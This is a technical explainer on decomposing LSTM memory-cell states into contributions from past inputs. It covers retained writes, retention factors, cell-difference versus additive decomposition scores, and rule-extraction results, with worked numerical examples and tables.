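# Contextual decomposition of LSTM cell states: attributing a memory cell to past inputs

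## How an LSTM stores information, and what it means to attribute a memory

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent neural network. It reads a sequence, such as a sentence or a weather record, one step at a time, and applies the same weights at every step to the new input and a summary of what came before. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the LSTM in 1997 because the training signal in earlier recurrent networks tended to fade over long sequences. They added a separate running memory, the cell state, which changes mostly by addition.

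Transformers have since replaced LSTMs in most work on language, but LSTMs remain common in forecasting physical systems, especially rivers. *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) reports that operational river-flow models still rely mainly on recurrent networks, though the paper's own Transformer matches or outperforms them. *AIFL* (Taccari, Tazi and colleagues, 2026) presents a new global river model built around a standard LSTM with 1,024 memory cells.

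After an LSTM has read forty words, its memory is a list of a few hundred numbers, with no labels to show which words produced them. Attributing the memory means splitting those numbers into parts that belong to particular past words or phrases. Two methods for this share a first author, W. James Murdoch, and are easy to confuse. *Automatic Rule Extraction from Long Short Term Memory Networks* (Murdoch and Szlam, February 2017) presents the additive cell decomposition, which writes the cell state as a sum with one term for each past step. *Beyond Word Importance* (Murdoch, Liu and Yu, ICLR 2018) presents contextual decomposition (CD), which starts from a chosen phrase and splits every state of the network into a part due to that phrase and a remainder. The 2018 paper also compares CD with the 2017 method, under the similar name "cell decomposition".

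### The six equations

At step $t$ the LSTM receives an input $x_t$. For text this is a word embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the word. Two lists carry over from the previous step: the cell state $c_{t-1}$, which is the memory itself, and the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, which is a filtered reading of that memory. Both start at zero. The network then computes

$$
\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
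i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + V_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + V_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + V_g h_{t-1} + b_g) && \text{candidate value}\\
c_t &= f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t && \text{cell state}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

The matrices $W$ and $V$ and the biases $b$ are fixed once training ends. The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\tanh$ maps it to a value between −1 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two lists coordinate by coordinate. Each coordinate of the cell state is called a memory cell, or unit.

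Despite its name, the forget gate sets how much of its old content the cell keeps, from none at 0 to all of it at 1. The candidate value $g_t$ is the proposed new content, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it enters the cell. Their product, $i_t \odot g_t$, is the write at step $t$. The output gate sets how much of the cell's content appears in the hidden state. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) describes the gates as controlling whether the network updates a cell, resets it to zero, or reveals it.

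The hidden state feeds into the gates of the next step and the output layer. At the end of the sequence, the output layer multiplies $h_T$ by another weight matrix to get a score for each class, called a logit, and then turns the logits into probabilities. A cell whose output gate is nearly shut therefore has almost no effect on the rest of the network. The cell still keeps its content, because the fifth equation carries the cell state forward without passing it through the hidden state.

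The plus sign in that equation sets the LSTM apart. Karpathy and colleagues explain that training signals pass backwards through a sum unchanged and continue until a forget gate close to zero cuts them off. The plus sign also lets us ask which step a piece of memory came from.

### One sentence in one memory cell

This example uses the review "dull start but superb ending" and one memory cell whose value falls with criticism and rises with praise. The gate values are invented, and the last two columns are calculated from them using the equations above.

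| Step | Word | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate value | Write | Cell after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dull | 0.90 | 0.80 | −0.75 | −0.600 | −0.600 |
| 2 | start | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.000 | −0.540 |
| 3 | but | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.000 | −0.108 |
| 4 | superb | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.720 | 0.623 |
| 5 | ending | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.561 |

"Dull" adds −0.600 to an empty cell. "Start" adds nothing and removes a tenth of the stored value. At "but", the forget gate drops to 0.20, which removes four fifths of what is stored. "Superb" then adds 0.720 to the remainder. The final value, 0.561, is the sum of 0.648 from "superb" and −0.087 from "dull".

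Suppose also that the output gate at the last step is 0.90 and that the output layer gives this unit a weight of 2 for the class "positive". The hidden value is 0.90 × tanh(0.561), or about 0.458, and the unit adds 0.915 to the positive logit.

Three quantities are easy to confuse: what an input adds to the cell, how much of that remains at the end, and how far the cell's content affects the prediction. The word "dull" added −0.600 to the cell, but only −0.087 of that remains at the end. The effect on the prediction also depends on the output gate. If the final output gate were 0.05 instead of 0.90, the cell would still hold 0.561 but would add only 0.051 to the logit.

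The answers to these questions differ even more for the word "but". It wrote nothing to the cell, so none of the final content comes from it. Yet if its forget gate had been 0.90, like those of its neighbours, −0.394 of "dull" would have survived. The cell would have ended at 0.254 and added 0.448 to the logit, about half as much as it did. So a word that adds nothing to the memory can still have a large effect on the prediction, by changing how much of other words' content the cell keeps. This calculation is too simple, since it holds all the other gates fixed. In a real network, a different hidden state after "but" would also change the gates at "superb" and "ending".

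### Why looking at the activations was not enough

The obvious way to find out what an LSTM remembers is to look at the values of its cells. Karpathy and colleagues trained networks to predict the next character in two texts, Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel. They then coloured each character by the value of a single cell at that point.

Some cells were interpretable. One tracked line length, starting high after each line break and falling slowly with every character until the next break. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments, or the brackets after an "if", and one became more active the deeper a block of code was indented. The quotation cell kept track of a passage of about 230 characters, although training never propagated errors back over more than 100. This is good evidence that LSTMs learn to hold information over long stretches of real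 text, an ability researchers had until then studied mainly in toy settings.

They also counted how often each gate was close to fully open (above 0.9) or fully shut (below 0.1). Several forget gates were open almost all the time, so their cells accumulated whatever came in. No forget gate was shut all the time, and no output gate was consistently open or shut.

However, in a May 2015 blog post, Karpathy put the readable cells at only about 5%, and said a large portion of the cells did nothing interpretable. He also called his readings of individual cells "slightly hand-wavy", because the state of such a network is large and spreads information over many units.

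A more basic problem is that even if every cell were readable, a cell's value would not determine which inputs produced it. The final value in the example above, 0.561, is a total of several contributions, and a review with a single mild compliment and no "dull" could leave the same value in the same cell. Gate values don't settle this either. A forget gate of 0.20 means that the cell lost most of its content at that step, but which inputs that content came from depends on everything that went in before.

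Murdoch and Szlam objected to reading raw activations because it is often unclear from them which inputs matter for which outputs. Murdoch and colleagues added that it is unclear how the individual activations combine into the prediction. The LSTM they trained on movie reviews had 168 cells, so each logit was a weighted sum of 168 hidden values, most of which had no clear meaning on their own.

### Attribution, completeness and faithfulness

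The goal of both papers was an attribution. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the usual formal definition in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. Let $F$ be the network's output for an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and let $x'$ be a baseline, a neutral input that stands for the absence of information. An attribution gives each $x_i$ a score $a_i$ for how much it added to the output, compared with the baseline. They justify the baseline by arguing that when people blame something for an outcome, they compare what happened with what would have happened without it. For text, the baseline can be an embedding made of zeros.

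The same definition applies to a memory, except that the quantity to explain is the cell state $c_T$ rather than a class score. The contributions come from past steps.

An attribution is complete if its contributions add up exactly to the quantity it is meant to explain. For a prediction with a baseline this means

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i = F(x) - F(x').$$

For a cell that starts at zero, a split is complete if the contributions add up to the cell's value. In the example, −0.087 and 0.648 add up to the cell's value of 0.561, so the split is complete.

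Completeness only requires the contributions to add up to the total, so many different attributions satisfy it. A method that assigned the whole 0.561 to "dull" and nothing to the other words would be complete but absurd. Products create a subtler ambiguity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, uses the example of $x_1 x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the standard answer gives each input half of the credit. With (1, 0) as the baseline, the second input gets all of it, since only that input changed. Both answers are complete, and neither contains an error. LSTMs have the same ambiguity because they contain many products. For example, the write is an input gate times a candidate value, and both depend on the current word and everything before it.

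Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the network computes, whether or not it looks sensible to people. It is much harder to check than completeness. If a method gives "superb" a negative score, the method may have split the credit badly, or the network may have learned something odd about the word. A sensible-looking score can also mislead, because a network can reach a sensible answer by a strange route. Sarpong and Commey note that there is no true attribution to measure against. Nine years earlier, Sundararajan and colleagues found that none of the empirical tests they could think of could separate a faulty method from a faulty model, or either one from the side effects of altering the input. They chose a method by its mathematical properties instead. That is reasonable, but the absurd split above shows that any one such property guarantees little.

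### Three general methods used for comparison

Tests of LSTM decompositions usually set them against methods that work on many kinds of network.

Gradient times input multiplies each input number by its gradient, the rate at which the output changes when that number alone changes slightly. A word's score is the sum of these products over all the numbers in its embedding.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, averages the slope along a straight line from the baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average by the distance that each input number travelled:

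$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + s\,(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,ds.$$

The result is complete for any function that is smooth almost everywhere, and in practice computing it takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

Occlusion, also called leave-one-out, runs the network again with one word removed, for instance by replacing its embedding with zeros. The word's score is the change in the output.

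Gradient times input can miss an input's effect where a function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the method gives the input no credit, even though the input alone raised the output. Sigmoid and tanh functions are nearly flat at their extremes, where Karpathy and colleagues found many gates. Integrated gradients avoids the problem because its path crosses the steep part of the function.

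Occlusion works in flat regions if removing the word moves the input out of them, but it can count the same credit twice. In the product $x_1 x_2$ with both inputs at 1, setting either input to zero reduces the output to zero, so each input gets a score of 1 and the scores add up to 2. Gradient times input gives the same scores, while integrated gradients from a zero baseline gives each input a half. Removing a word may also produce a sentence unlike anything in the training data, so the model's output may drop because the input is strange rather than because the word was important.

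All three methods attribute the final score to the words without explaining what the memory holds in between. They can detect that "but" matters in "dull start but superb ending", but they cannot tell whether a word matters because its own content is still in the cell or because it erased another word's content.

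## Unrolling the cell state into past writes

An LSTM updates a memory cell by scaling the old value and adding a new write, so the cell's final value is exactly a sum with one term for each step. Each term is the amount of that step's write that remains in the cell at the end. The sum does not identify which words made a write large or small, positive or negative.

### Deriving the sum

Take one memory cell that starts empty, so $c_0 = 0$. At step 1 the forget gate has nothing to scale, and the cell holds only the first write. Substituting that value into the equation for step 2, and the result into the equation for step 3, gives

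$$
\begin{aligned}
c_1 &= i_1 g_1\\
c_2 &= f_2\, i_1 g_1 + i_2 g_2\\
c_3 &= f_3 f_2\, i_1 g_1 + f_3\, i_2 g_2 + i_3 g_3
\end{aligned}
$$

Each further step multiplies all the existing terms by one more forget gate and adds one new term. After $T$ steps the cell therefore holds

$$c_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\prod_{k=t+1}^{T} f_k\Big)\, i_t\, g_t = \sum_{t=1}^{T} e_{t,T}.$$

The product in brackets is the retention factor of step $t$, the share of that step's write still in the cell at step $T$. For the last step, the product has no factors and equals 1. The whole term, $e_{t,T}$, is the retained write.

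The cell equation applies to each coordinate separately, so each memory cell has its own sum and retention factors. A word's content can therefore persist in one cell and disappear from another.

Murdoch and Szlam (2017) built the additive cell decomposition on this sum. Levy, Lee and colleagues (2018) derived the same formula in *Long Short-Term Memory as a Dynamically Computed Element-wise Weighted Sum*, but used it to argue that the sum is the main reason LSTMs work. If the cell starts with a nonzero value $c_0$, as when a language model carries its memory over from the previous stretch of text, the sum gains one more term, $c_0$ times all the forget gates.

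The earliest LSTMs had no forget gates, so all their retention factors were 1 and a cell held the sum of everything written to it. Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000), in *Learning to Forget*, found that this design failed on continual versions of problems it could otherwise solve, and that adding forget gates fixed this.

### A three-step example

Suppose a cell receives writes of 0.72, −0.05 and 0.30, with a forget gate of 0.95 at step 2 and 0.5 at step 3.

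| Step | Write | Forget gate | Cell after the step | Retention factor up to step 3 | Retained write |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | – | 0.720 | 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475 | 0.342 |
| 2 | −0.05 | 0.95 | 0.634 | 0.5 | −0.025 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.617 | 1 | 0.300 |

The retained writes add up to 0.617, the same value the cell reaches when we run the steps in order. The oldest write still contributes the most, although the cell has lost more than half of it.

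Large contributions can cancel and leave a small total. If the third write were −0.30 instead of 0.30, the cell would end at 0.017, the sum of 0.342, −0.025 and −0.300.

Since every forget gate lies between 0 and 1, a retained write can shrink but can never grow or change sign. Levy and colleagues point out that this favours nearby words, because the weight on a past step can only fall over time. The cell also cannot recover erased content. If that content seems to come back, a later step must have written it again, and it appears in that step's term of the sum.

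### How quickly retained writes fade

With a constant forget gate $f$, the retention factor after $n$ steps is $f^n$. Small differences between gates that are nearly open become large over a long sentence:

| Forget gate | Retained after 10 steps | Retained after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 90.4% | 60.5% |

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, give the rule of thumb that a cell's forget gate should be near $1 - 1/T$ for the cell to remember over about $T$ steps. A gate of 0.9 corresponds to about 10 steps and a gate of 0.99 to about 100.

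Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, define a cell's timescale as $-1/\log f$, where $f$ is the forget gate's value. This is the number of steps the cell's content takes to shrink to about 37% of its starting value. To derive it, they assume that no input arrives after a certain step and that no information returns to the cell through the hidden state. For trained networks, they estimate the timescale from the cell's average forget gate value on test text.

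These timescales affect performance. Mahto and colleagues fixed the gate biases in the first two layers of a three-layer language model, so that the second layer's timescales ranged from a few steps to thousands. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, fell from 61.40 to 59.69 on the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, and predictions improved most for rare words.

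However, the average forget gate is a poor guide to how much of a particular write the cell keeps. Suppose nine gates are at 0.99 and one is at 0.09. Their average is 0.90, which suggests that the cell keeps 34.9% of the write over ten steps. It actually keeps 8.2%, the product of the ten gates, because the one nearly shut gate erases most of the content. Within any one stretch of text, an estimate based on the average can be too high but never too low. *The RNN Homunculus* (Fan, Manolache and van Gemert, 2026) adds that even a high forget gate does not keep the cell's value constant, since new writes change it too.

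### Direct and indirect influence

The sum is exact, but it divides the cell state by time step, not by word. The input gate and the candidate value both depend on the hidden state $h_{t-1}$, so the write at step $t$ depends on every word up to and including word $t$. The forget gates that later scale this write also depend on the words that follow, so every term can depend on every word in the sentence.

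An input therefore influences a cell directly if what the network wrote on reading it is still there. It can also influence the cell indirectly by changing how much other steps contribute, either through the forget gates that scale earlier writes or through the hidden state that shapes later ones. In the earlier example "dull start but superb ending", the word "but" had only indirect influence, because on reading it the network wrote nothing to the cell and erased most of what it had written for "dull".

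Indirect influence can even reverse the sign of a later write. Consider a network with two memory cells, one that registers negation and one that tracks sentiment. The input is either "very good" or "not good", and neither "very" nor "not" writes anything to the sentiment cell. The negation cell's hidden value is 0 after "very" and 0.5 after "not". At "good", this value feeds into the sentiment cell's candidate with a weight of −3, and the word itself adds 0.8. The sum is 0.8 after "very" and −0.7 after "not". The input gate is 0.9 both times, so "good" writes a positive value in the first case and a negative value in the second.

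| First word | Sum inside the tanh at "good" | Candidate value | Write at "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| very | 0.8 + (−3 × 0) = 0.8 | 0.664 | 0.598 |
| not | 0.8 + (−3 × 0.5) = −0.7 | −0.604 | −0.544 |

For "not good", the sum of retained writes attributes 0 to step 1 and −0.544 to step 2. These values correctly show when the content entered the cell. But if we treat them as the words' contributions, "good" looks negative and "not" looks irrelevant, even though replacing "not" with "very" would raise the cell's value by 1.142.

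Murdoch and Szlam interpreted each term as the contribution of one word to the cell state. In the 2018 paper on contextual decomposition, Murdoch and colleagues identified the mixing of the current word with prior context as the difficulty. One example is "used to be my favorite", where "used to be" reverses the strongly positive meaning of "favorite".

The hidden state can also move content from one cell to another. Suppose the network writes a fact to one cell at step 3, reads it out at step 20 and writes it to a second cell at step 21. In the sum for the second cell, that content appears as a write at step 21, although it came from step 3. A long memory that moves from cell to cell will therefore look like a series of short ones.

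Some tasks leave no sensible way to credit individual words. Fan and colleagues trained networks to report whether the first and last tokens of a sequence differed, where each was 0 or 1 and the tokens in between were irrelevant. Knowing only one of the two tokens leaves both answers equally likely, so only the combination is informative. Dividing the credit between them is therefore as ambiguous as it was for the product $x_1 x_2$. When 40% of the training sequences had the two tokens close together near the end, LSTMs reached 100% accuracy on the long version up to a length of 80 and roughly 85–95% beyond that.

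The title of their paper refers to a circular explanation. People often explain an LSTM's long memory by its forget gates, which can stay open and protect the cell's content. But the network has to learn to compute the right gate values from its own hidden state. When all the training sequences had the tokens far apart, the same LSTMs performed closer to chance as the sequences grew longer. Their paper is about learning, but attribution has the same circularity. A retention factor shows that a cell kept 90% of a write, but not which words caused the network to keep it.

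### The retention factor and the full derivative

Another measure of an old memory's importance is the derivative of $c_T$ with respect to $c_t$, which is how much the final memory changes per small change in the old one. This derivative would equal the retention factor if all the gates and candidate values stayed fixed. In a running network they vary, because a change in the cell changes the hidden state, which feeds into the next step's gates and candidate.

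For a network with a single memory cell, the full derivative over one step is

$$
\frac{dc_{t+1}}{dc_t} = f_{t+1} + o_t\,(1-\tanh^2 c_t)\Big[\,c_t\, f_{t+1}(1-f_{t+1})\,v_f + g_{t+1}\, i_{t+1}(1-i_{t+1})\,v_i + i_{t+1}(1-g_{t+1}^2)\,v_g\Big].
$$

Here $v_f$, $v_i$ and $v_g$ are the weights from the hidden state to the forget gate, the input gate and the candidate value. The first term, $f_{t+1}$, is the retention factor. The factor before the square brackets is the rate at which the hidden state changes with the cell. The terms inside the brackets are the effects of a change in the hidden state on forgetting, the input gate and the candidate value.

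The first two steps of the numerical example show how much the full derivative can differ from the retention factor. The cell holds 0.72 after step 1, and the forget gate at step 2 is 0.95. Let the output gate at step 1 be 0.8, and let the write of −0.05 come from an input gate of 0.5 and a candidate value of −0.1. Let $v_f$ and $v_i$ be 1. The retention factor is 0.95 regardless of $v_g$, but the full derivative changes with it. If $v_g$ is 2, the derivative is 1.445, so a small increase in the first memory produces a larger increase in the second. If $v_g$ is −2, the derivative is 0.464, because a lower candidate value partly offsets the increase.

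With many cells, the three weights become matrices, and a change in one cell can alter any other. Over two or more steps, the output gates add paths because they also depend on the hidden state. In *Learnability Window in Gated Recurrent Neural Networks*, Livi (2025) separates the full derivative into a part that contains the product of forget gates and stays in the cell, and corrections for paths that leave the cell and return. In the approximation, Livi keeps paths that leave and return once but drops the terms that link different cells, because those terms cannot be assigned a single-cell timescale.

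The retention factor is the share of a past write that is still part of the cell's value, whereas the derivative measures how much the final value would change if the old value changed slightly. Only the retained writes are guaranteed to add up to $c_T$. In the example with $v_g = 2$, multiplying the first write by its derivative gives 1.04, well above the cell's total of 0.634 at that point.

Evidence on the relative size of the two kinds of path comes mostly from research on training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997) cut off the gradient at certain points in the network so that training errors flowed back through the cell without growing or fading. Modern training usually computes the full derivative. *h-detach* (Kanuparthi, Arpit and colleagues, 2018) splits that derivative into contributions through the cell state and through the hidden state. The cell-state contributions stay bounded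 over a fixed number of steps, while the hidden-state contributions grow with the recurrent weights and can far exceed the cell-state ones when those weights are large.

Further experiments randomly blocked the gradient through either the hidden state or the cell state during training. In one task the network had to reproduce ten symbols after a delay of 300 steps. Ordinary training reached about 82% accuracy at best, while blocking part of the hidden-state gradient raised it to 100%. Blocking the cell-state gradient slowed learning. With a delay of 100 steps, training had not converged after 500 passes through the data, whereas most ordinary runs converged in about 150. On handwritten digits read one pixel at a time, no run with the cell-state gradient partly blocked passed 60% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for ordinary training.

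These results show that the direct path carries much of the signal for learning long-range memory, at least in tasks designed to require it. They don't show that indirect influence is small after training, because the method changed only the gradients, not the forward computation. Blocking the hidden-state gradient also didn't help in language modelling, where the memories that matter may be shorter or depend more on context.

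*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026) reviews mathematical analyses in which, under certain assumptions, the forget gate mainly determines an LSTM's timescale. These analyses support using retention factors to estimate how long a cell retains information, but they are weaker support for using those factors to decide which word was responsible for the cell's content.

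### Removing the hidden state from the writes

If earlier words could not affect later writes, it would be much safer to attribute each write to a single word. Levy and colleagues built LSTMs with this restriction to see how much performance they would lose. They regard a standard LSTM as a combination of two recurrent systems, a simple recurrent network that produces the candidate values and a memory cell that adds them up with weights set by the gates.

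Their main simplification replaced the candidate with $W_g x_t$, a linear function of the current input that ignores the hidden state. A second version also removed the output gate. A third kept the simplified candidate and computed the gates from the current input alone, so the only connection between steps was the addition inside the memory cell. For comparison, they trained a simple recurrent network with no gates or memory cell.

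They tested these models on predicting the next word in the Penn Treebank, answering questions about short passages, parsing the grammar of English sentences, and translating English into German. For question answering, they used two existing systems, BiDAF and DrQA, and replaced only the LSTMs inside them. The table gives perplexity for word prediction, where lower is better, and standard accuracy scores for the other tasks, where higher is better.

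| Task | Full LSTM | Candidate ignores hidden state | Same, without output gate | Candidate and gates ignore hidden state | No gates or memory cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction, medium model (perplexity) | 83.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 83.3 | 140.9 |
| Word prediction, large model (perplexity) | 78.8 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 82.9 | 126.1 |
| Questions, BiDAF (F1) | 77.5 | 78.2 | 77.2 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
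| Questions, DrQA (F1) | 78.2 | 77.2 | 77.9 | 77.2 | 66.5 |
| Parsing (labelled attachment score) | 88.05 | 88.49 | 88.31 | 87.96 | 84.61 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 38.19 | 37.84 | 38.36 | 36.98 | 26.52 |

Making the candidate ignore the hidden state worsened results by at most one point on any task and improved word prediction, even though Levy and colleagues used settings that others had tuned for full LSTMs. Removing the gates and memory cell did far more damage. Making both the candidate and the gates ignore the hidden state barely changed parsing results, but it lowered the translation score by 1.2 points and raised the large language model's perplexity by 4.1. The full LSTM's figures are averages of five runs and the others are single figures, so differences of a few tenths mean little.

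In the model with the simplified candidate, the current input alone determines the sign of each write, because the input gate is always positive. The reversal in the "not good" example therefore cannot happen. But earlier words can still change the size of a write, and this can change how a word affects the score. Suppose a cell's input gate opens for "good" only after "not", and the output layer is weighted so that this write lowers the review's score. Then "good" lowers the score because it follows "not", even though the sign of the write has not changed.

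When the gates also ignore the hidden state, each retained write depends only on its own input and on the later inputs that set the forget gates. This holds only within a single layer. The parser and the translation system stack several LSTM layers, so the current input to an upper layer is the output of a lower one, which already combines information from many words.

Levy and colleagues also plotted the weights that a simplified model placed on past words. Each weight combines the input gate with the later forget gates. In the language model, weights on common function words faded quickly, while weights on rarer words that signalled the topic lasted a long time. In the parser, weights on function words useful for grammar were more likely to persist, and the weight on a phrase's main word often lasted until the phrase ended. These patterns make sense, but the plots reduce all the cells to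 one magnitude per word. They leave out the candidate values, so they show how strongly the model kept a word's content but not whether that content was positive or negative.

The experiments show that a network can do these tasks well without letting the hidden state shape its candidate values, but a standard LSTM has the extra connections available during training and may still use them. Average scores could also hide a dependence that matters mainly in a small number of sentences, such as those with negation. So in a standard LSTM, a retained write of −0.544 at "good" measures what remains in the cell from the step at which the network read "good", but not how much of that value is due to "not". Determining that requires examining the gates and the candidate value.

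## From retained writes to word scores

A retained write measures what is in the memory, but we usually want to know how far a word moved the prediction. The cell's content passes through tanh, the last output gate and the output weights before it becomes part of a logit. The gate and the weights only multiply, so they can be applied to each term of a sum separately, but tanh can't because it flattens large values. In the three-step example, the retained writes 0.342, −0.025 and 0.300 add up to 0.617, and tanh(0.617) is 0.549. Applying tanh to each write first and then adding gives 0.596. A complete set of word scores has to divide this difference among the words somehow.

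### Two ways to score a word

Murdoch and Szlam solve this by taking differences. In any list of values that starts at 0 and ends at $c_T$, the changes in tanh from one value to the next add up to $\tanh(c_T)$. They define two scores, each using a different list.

The cell-difference score uses the values the cell held as the network read the text. With $W_i$ as the output weights for class $i$, the score of the word at step $t$ is

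$$D_{i,t} = W_i\big(o_T \odot (\tanh(c_t) - \tanh(c_{t-1}))\big).$$

Every step uses the last output gate, $o_T$, because only that gate stands between the final memory and the prediction.

This score ignores what happened to the memory after step $t$. A word that wrote a large value keeps its large score even if the network erased the value two words later. Murdoch and Szlam found that this produced many false positives, so they replaced the cell's past values with partial sums of the retained writes:

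$$A_{i,t} = W_i\Big(o_T \odot \Big[\tanh\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t} e_{k,T}\Big) - \tanh\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{t-1} e_{k,T}\Big)\Big]\Big).$$

The partial sum up to step $t$ equals $c_t$ multiplied by all later forget gates, which is the part of the memory at step $t$ that remains at the final step. In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) call this part's contribution to the logit the "net load" of step $t$. A word's decomposition score is therefore the gain in net load when the network reads it.

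Each set of scores adds up to the logit $W_i h_T$. Murdoch and Szlam write the scores as factors, $e^{D_{i,t}}$ and $e^{A_{i,t}}$, so the factors in each set multiply to $e^{W_i h_T}$. A factor of 1 means that the word had no effect.

The table continues the example, with the last output gate and the output weight both set to 1.

| Step | Write | Retained write | Cell-difference score | Decomposition score | Decomposition score, reverse order |
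|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.342 | 0.617 | 0.329 | 0.281 |
| 2 | −0.05 | −0.025 | −0.056 | −0.022 | −0.023 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.300 | −0.012 | 0.242 | 0.291 |
| Total | | 0.617 | 0.549 | 0.549 | 0.549 |

Step 3 wrote +0.30 to the cell, but its cell-difference score is slightly negative because the forget gate removed 0.317 of old content at the same step. The cell-difference score attributes this loss to step 3, whereas the decomposition score attributes it to the earlier steps that wrote the lost content and gives step 3 a score of 0.242.

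The cell-difference score does capture part of the indirect influence that retained writes leave out, though, because it includes a word's effect on old content through the forget gate. In "dull start but superb ending", the cell rose from −0.540 to −0.108 at "but", because the forget gate erased most of what "dull" had written. With the same settings of 1, the cell-difference scores are −0.537 for "dull" and 0.385 for "but", while the decomposition scores are −0.087 and 0. Both sets of scores add up exactly. By the cell-difference scores, "but" undoes the damage done by "dull", whereas by the decomposition scores, "dull" does little damage and "but" does nothing. However, the cell-difference score also attributes ordinary fading to a word that may have had little to do with it.

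### The effect of the order of addition

The last column of the table adds the same three retained writes from the last step to the first. Step 3 now gets 0.291 instead of 0.242, and step 1 gets 0.281 instead of 0.329. The most important word has changed, although the network and the retained writes are the same.

The cause is the flattening of tanh. If two steps each leave a retained write of 1.0 in a cell, the one added first is assigned tanh(1) = 0.762. The other is assigned only tanh(2) − tanh(1) = 0.202, because tanh rises less between 1 and 2 than between 0 and 1. Murdoch and Szlam add the writes in reading order, so when several words push a cell in the same direction, the earliest gets the most credit. The LSTM itself doesn't require this order, since it applies tanh only once, to the total. Contextual decomposition reduces the problem by averaging over orders.

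The bias is small when the cell's values are close to zero, where tanh is nearly a straight line. It matters most in cells that accumulate a lot of content, which are often the ones with long memories.

### From word scores to phrases and rules

Murdoch and Szlam wanted to summarise a whole network, so they searched for phrases with consistently high scores. For a two-class problem such as positive and negative reviews, they score a phrase as

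$$S_1 = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_n \prod_{t \in n} e^{A_{1,t}}}{\operatorname{mean}_n \prod_{t \in n} e^{A_{2,t}}}, \qquad S_2 = \frac{1}{S_1},$$

where $n$ runs over all occurrences of the phrase in a collection of documents. The numerator is the phrase's average contribution to class 1, and the denominator is its average contribution to class 2. The larger of $S_1$ and $S_2$ becomes the phrase's score and determines its class. The same formula works with cell-difference scores.

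Scoring every possible phrase would take too long, so the phrases scored were limited to runs of consecutive words in which every word had a factor above 1.1 for one of the classes. In the example, the decomposition gives factors of 1.39, 0.98 and 1.27, so steps 1 and 3 pass. With cell differences, the factor of step 3 is 0.99, so only step 1 passes.

The search produced phrases of one to five words, which Murdoch and Szlam sorted by score and used as a classifier. Given a new review, the classifier returns the class of the first phrase on the list that appears in the text. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of sentences from film reviews, the top phrases included "riveting documentary" and "is a real charmer" for positive reviews, and "pretentious mess" and "never catches fire" for negative ones.

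They also adapted the method to WikiMovies, a set of more than 100,000 questions about films paired with Wikipedia articles. One LSTM reads the question and turns it into a list of numbers. A second LSTM reads the article with those numbers attached to every word, and estimates whether each named entity is the answer. They searched only phrases that ended at an entity and let a placeholder stand for any entity, which gave patterns such as "written by" followed by the placeholder.

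For comparison, they ran the search with gradient scores, which measure how sensitive the model is to small changes in a word's embedding. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. For WikiMovies, this is the share of questions whose top answer was correct.

| Model | Yelp reviews | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | WikiMovies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 95.3 | 87.3 | 80.1 |
| Rules from the additive cell decomposition | 86.5 | 76.2 | 74.3 |
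| Rules from cell differences | 81.2 | 77.4 | 69.4 |
| Rules from gradients | 65.0 | 68.0 | 57.4 |

The decomposition beat cell differences by 5.3 points on Yelp, but cell differences did 1.2 points better on the Treebank, so Murdoch and Szlam's statement that the decomposition equals or outperforms cell differences on the sentiment data holds only for Yelp. The Treebank gap is about 22 of the 1,821 test sentences, which is weak evidence in either direction. The Yelp result is much firmer because it comes from 38,000 test reviews. Those reviews average 160 words, which gives the network more time to forget what it stored early on. Murdoch and Szlam similarly suggest that longer texts offer more chances for false positives.

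On WikiMovies, the decomposition's advantage depended on the type of question. When the answer was a film's genre, the decomposition rules reached 65%, against 42% for cell differences and 21% for gradients. When the answer was the film itself, the three sets of rules were within two points of each other. The articles tend to open with the film's title, so precise word scores may not have mattered for these questions.

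### Accuracy and agreement with the network

All three sets of rules came from the same LSTM through nearly the same search, so the differences between them are evidence about the scores. The decomposition was better at finding phrases that predict the right answer, at least in long texts, but this doesn't show that its scores describe what the LSTM computes.

One reason is that the table compares the rules with the correct labels, not with the LSTM's predictions. On the Treebank, the LSTM was wrong on 12.7% of sentences and the decomposition rules on 23.8%. With these error rates, the two could agree on anywhere from 63.5% of sentences, if they never failed on the same one, to 88.9%, if the rules failed wherever the LSTM did.

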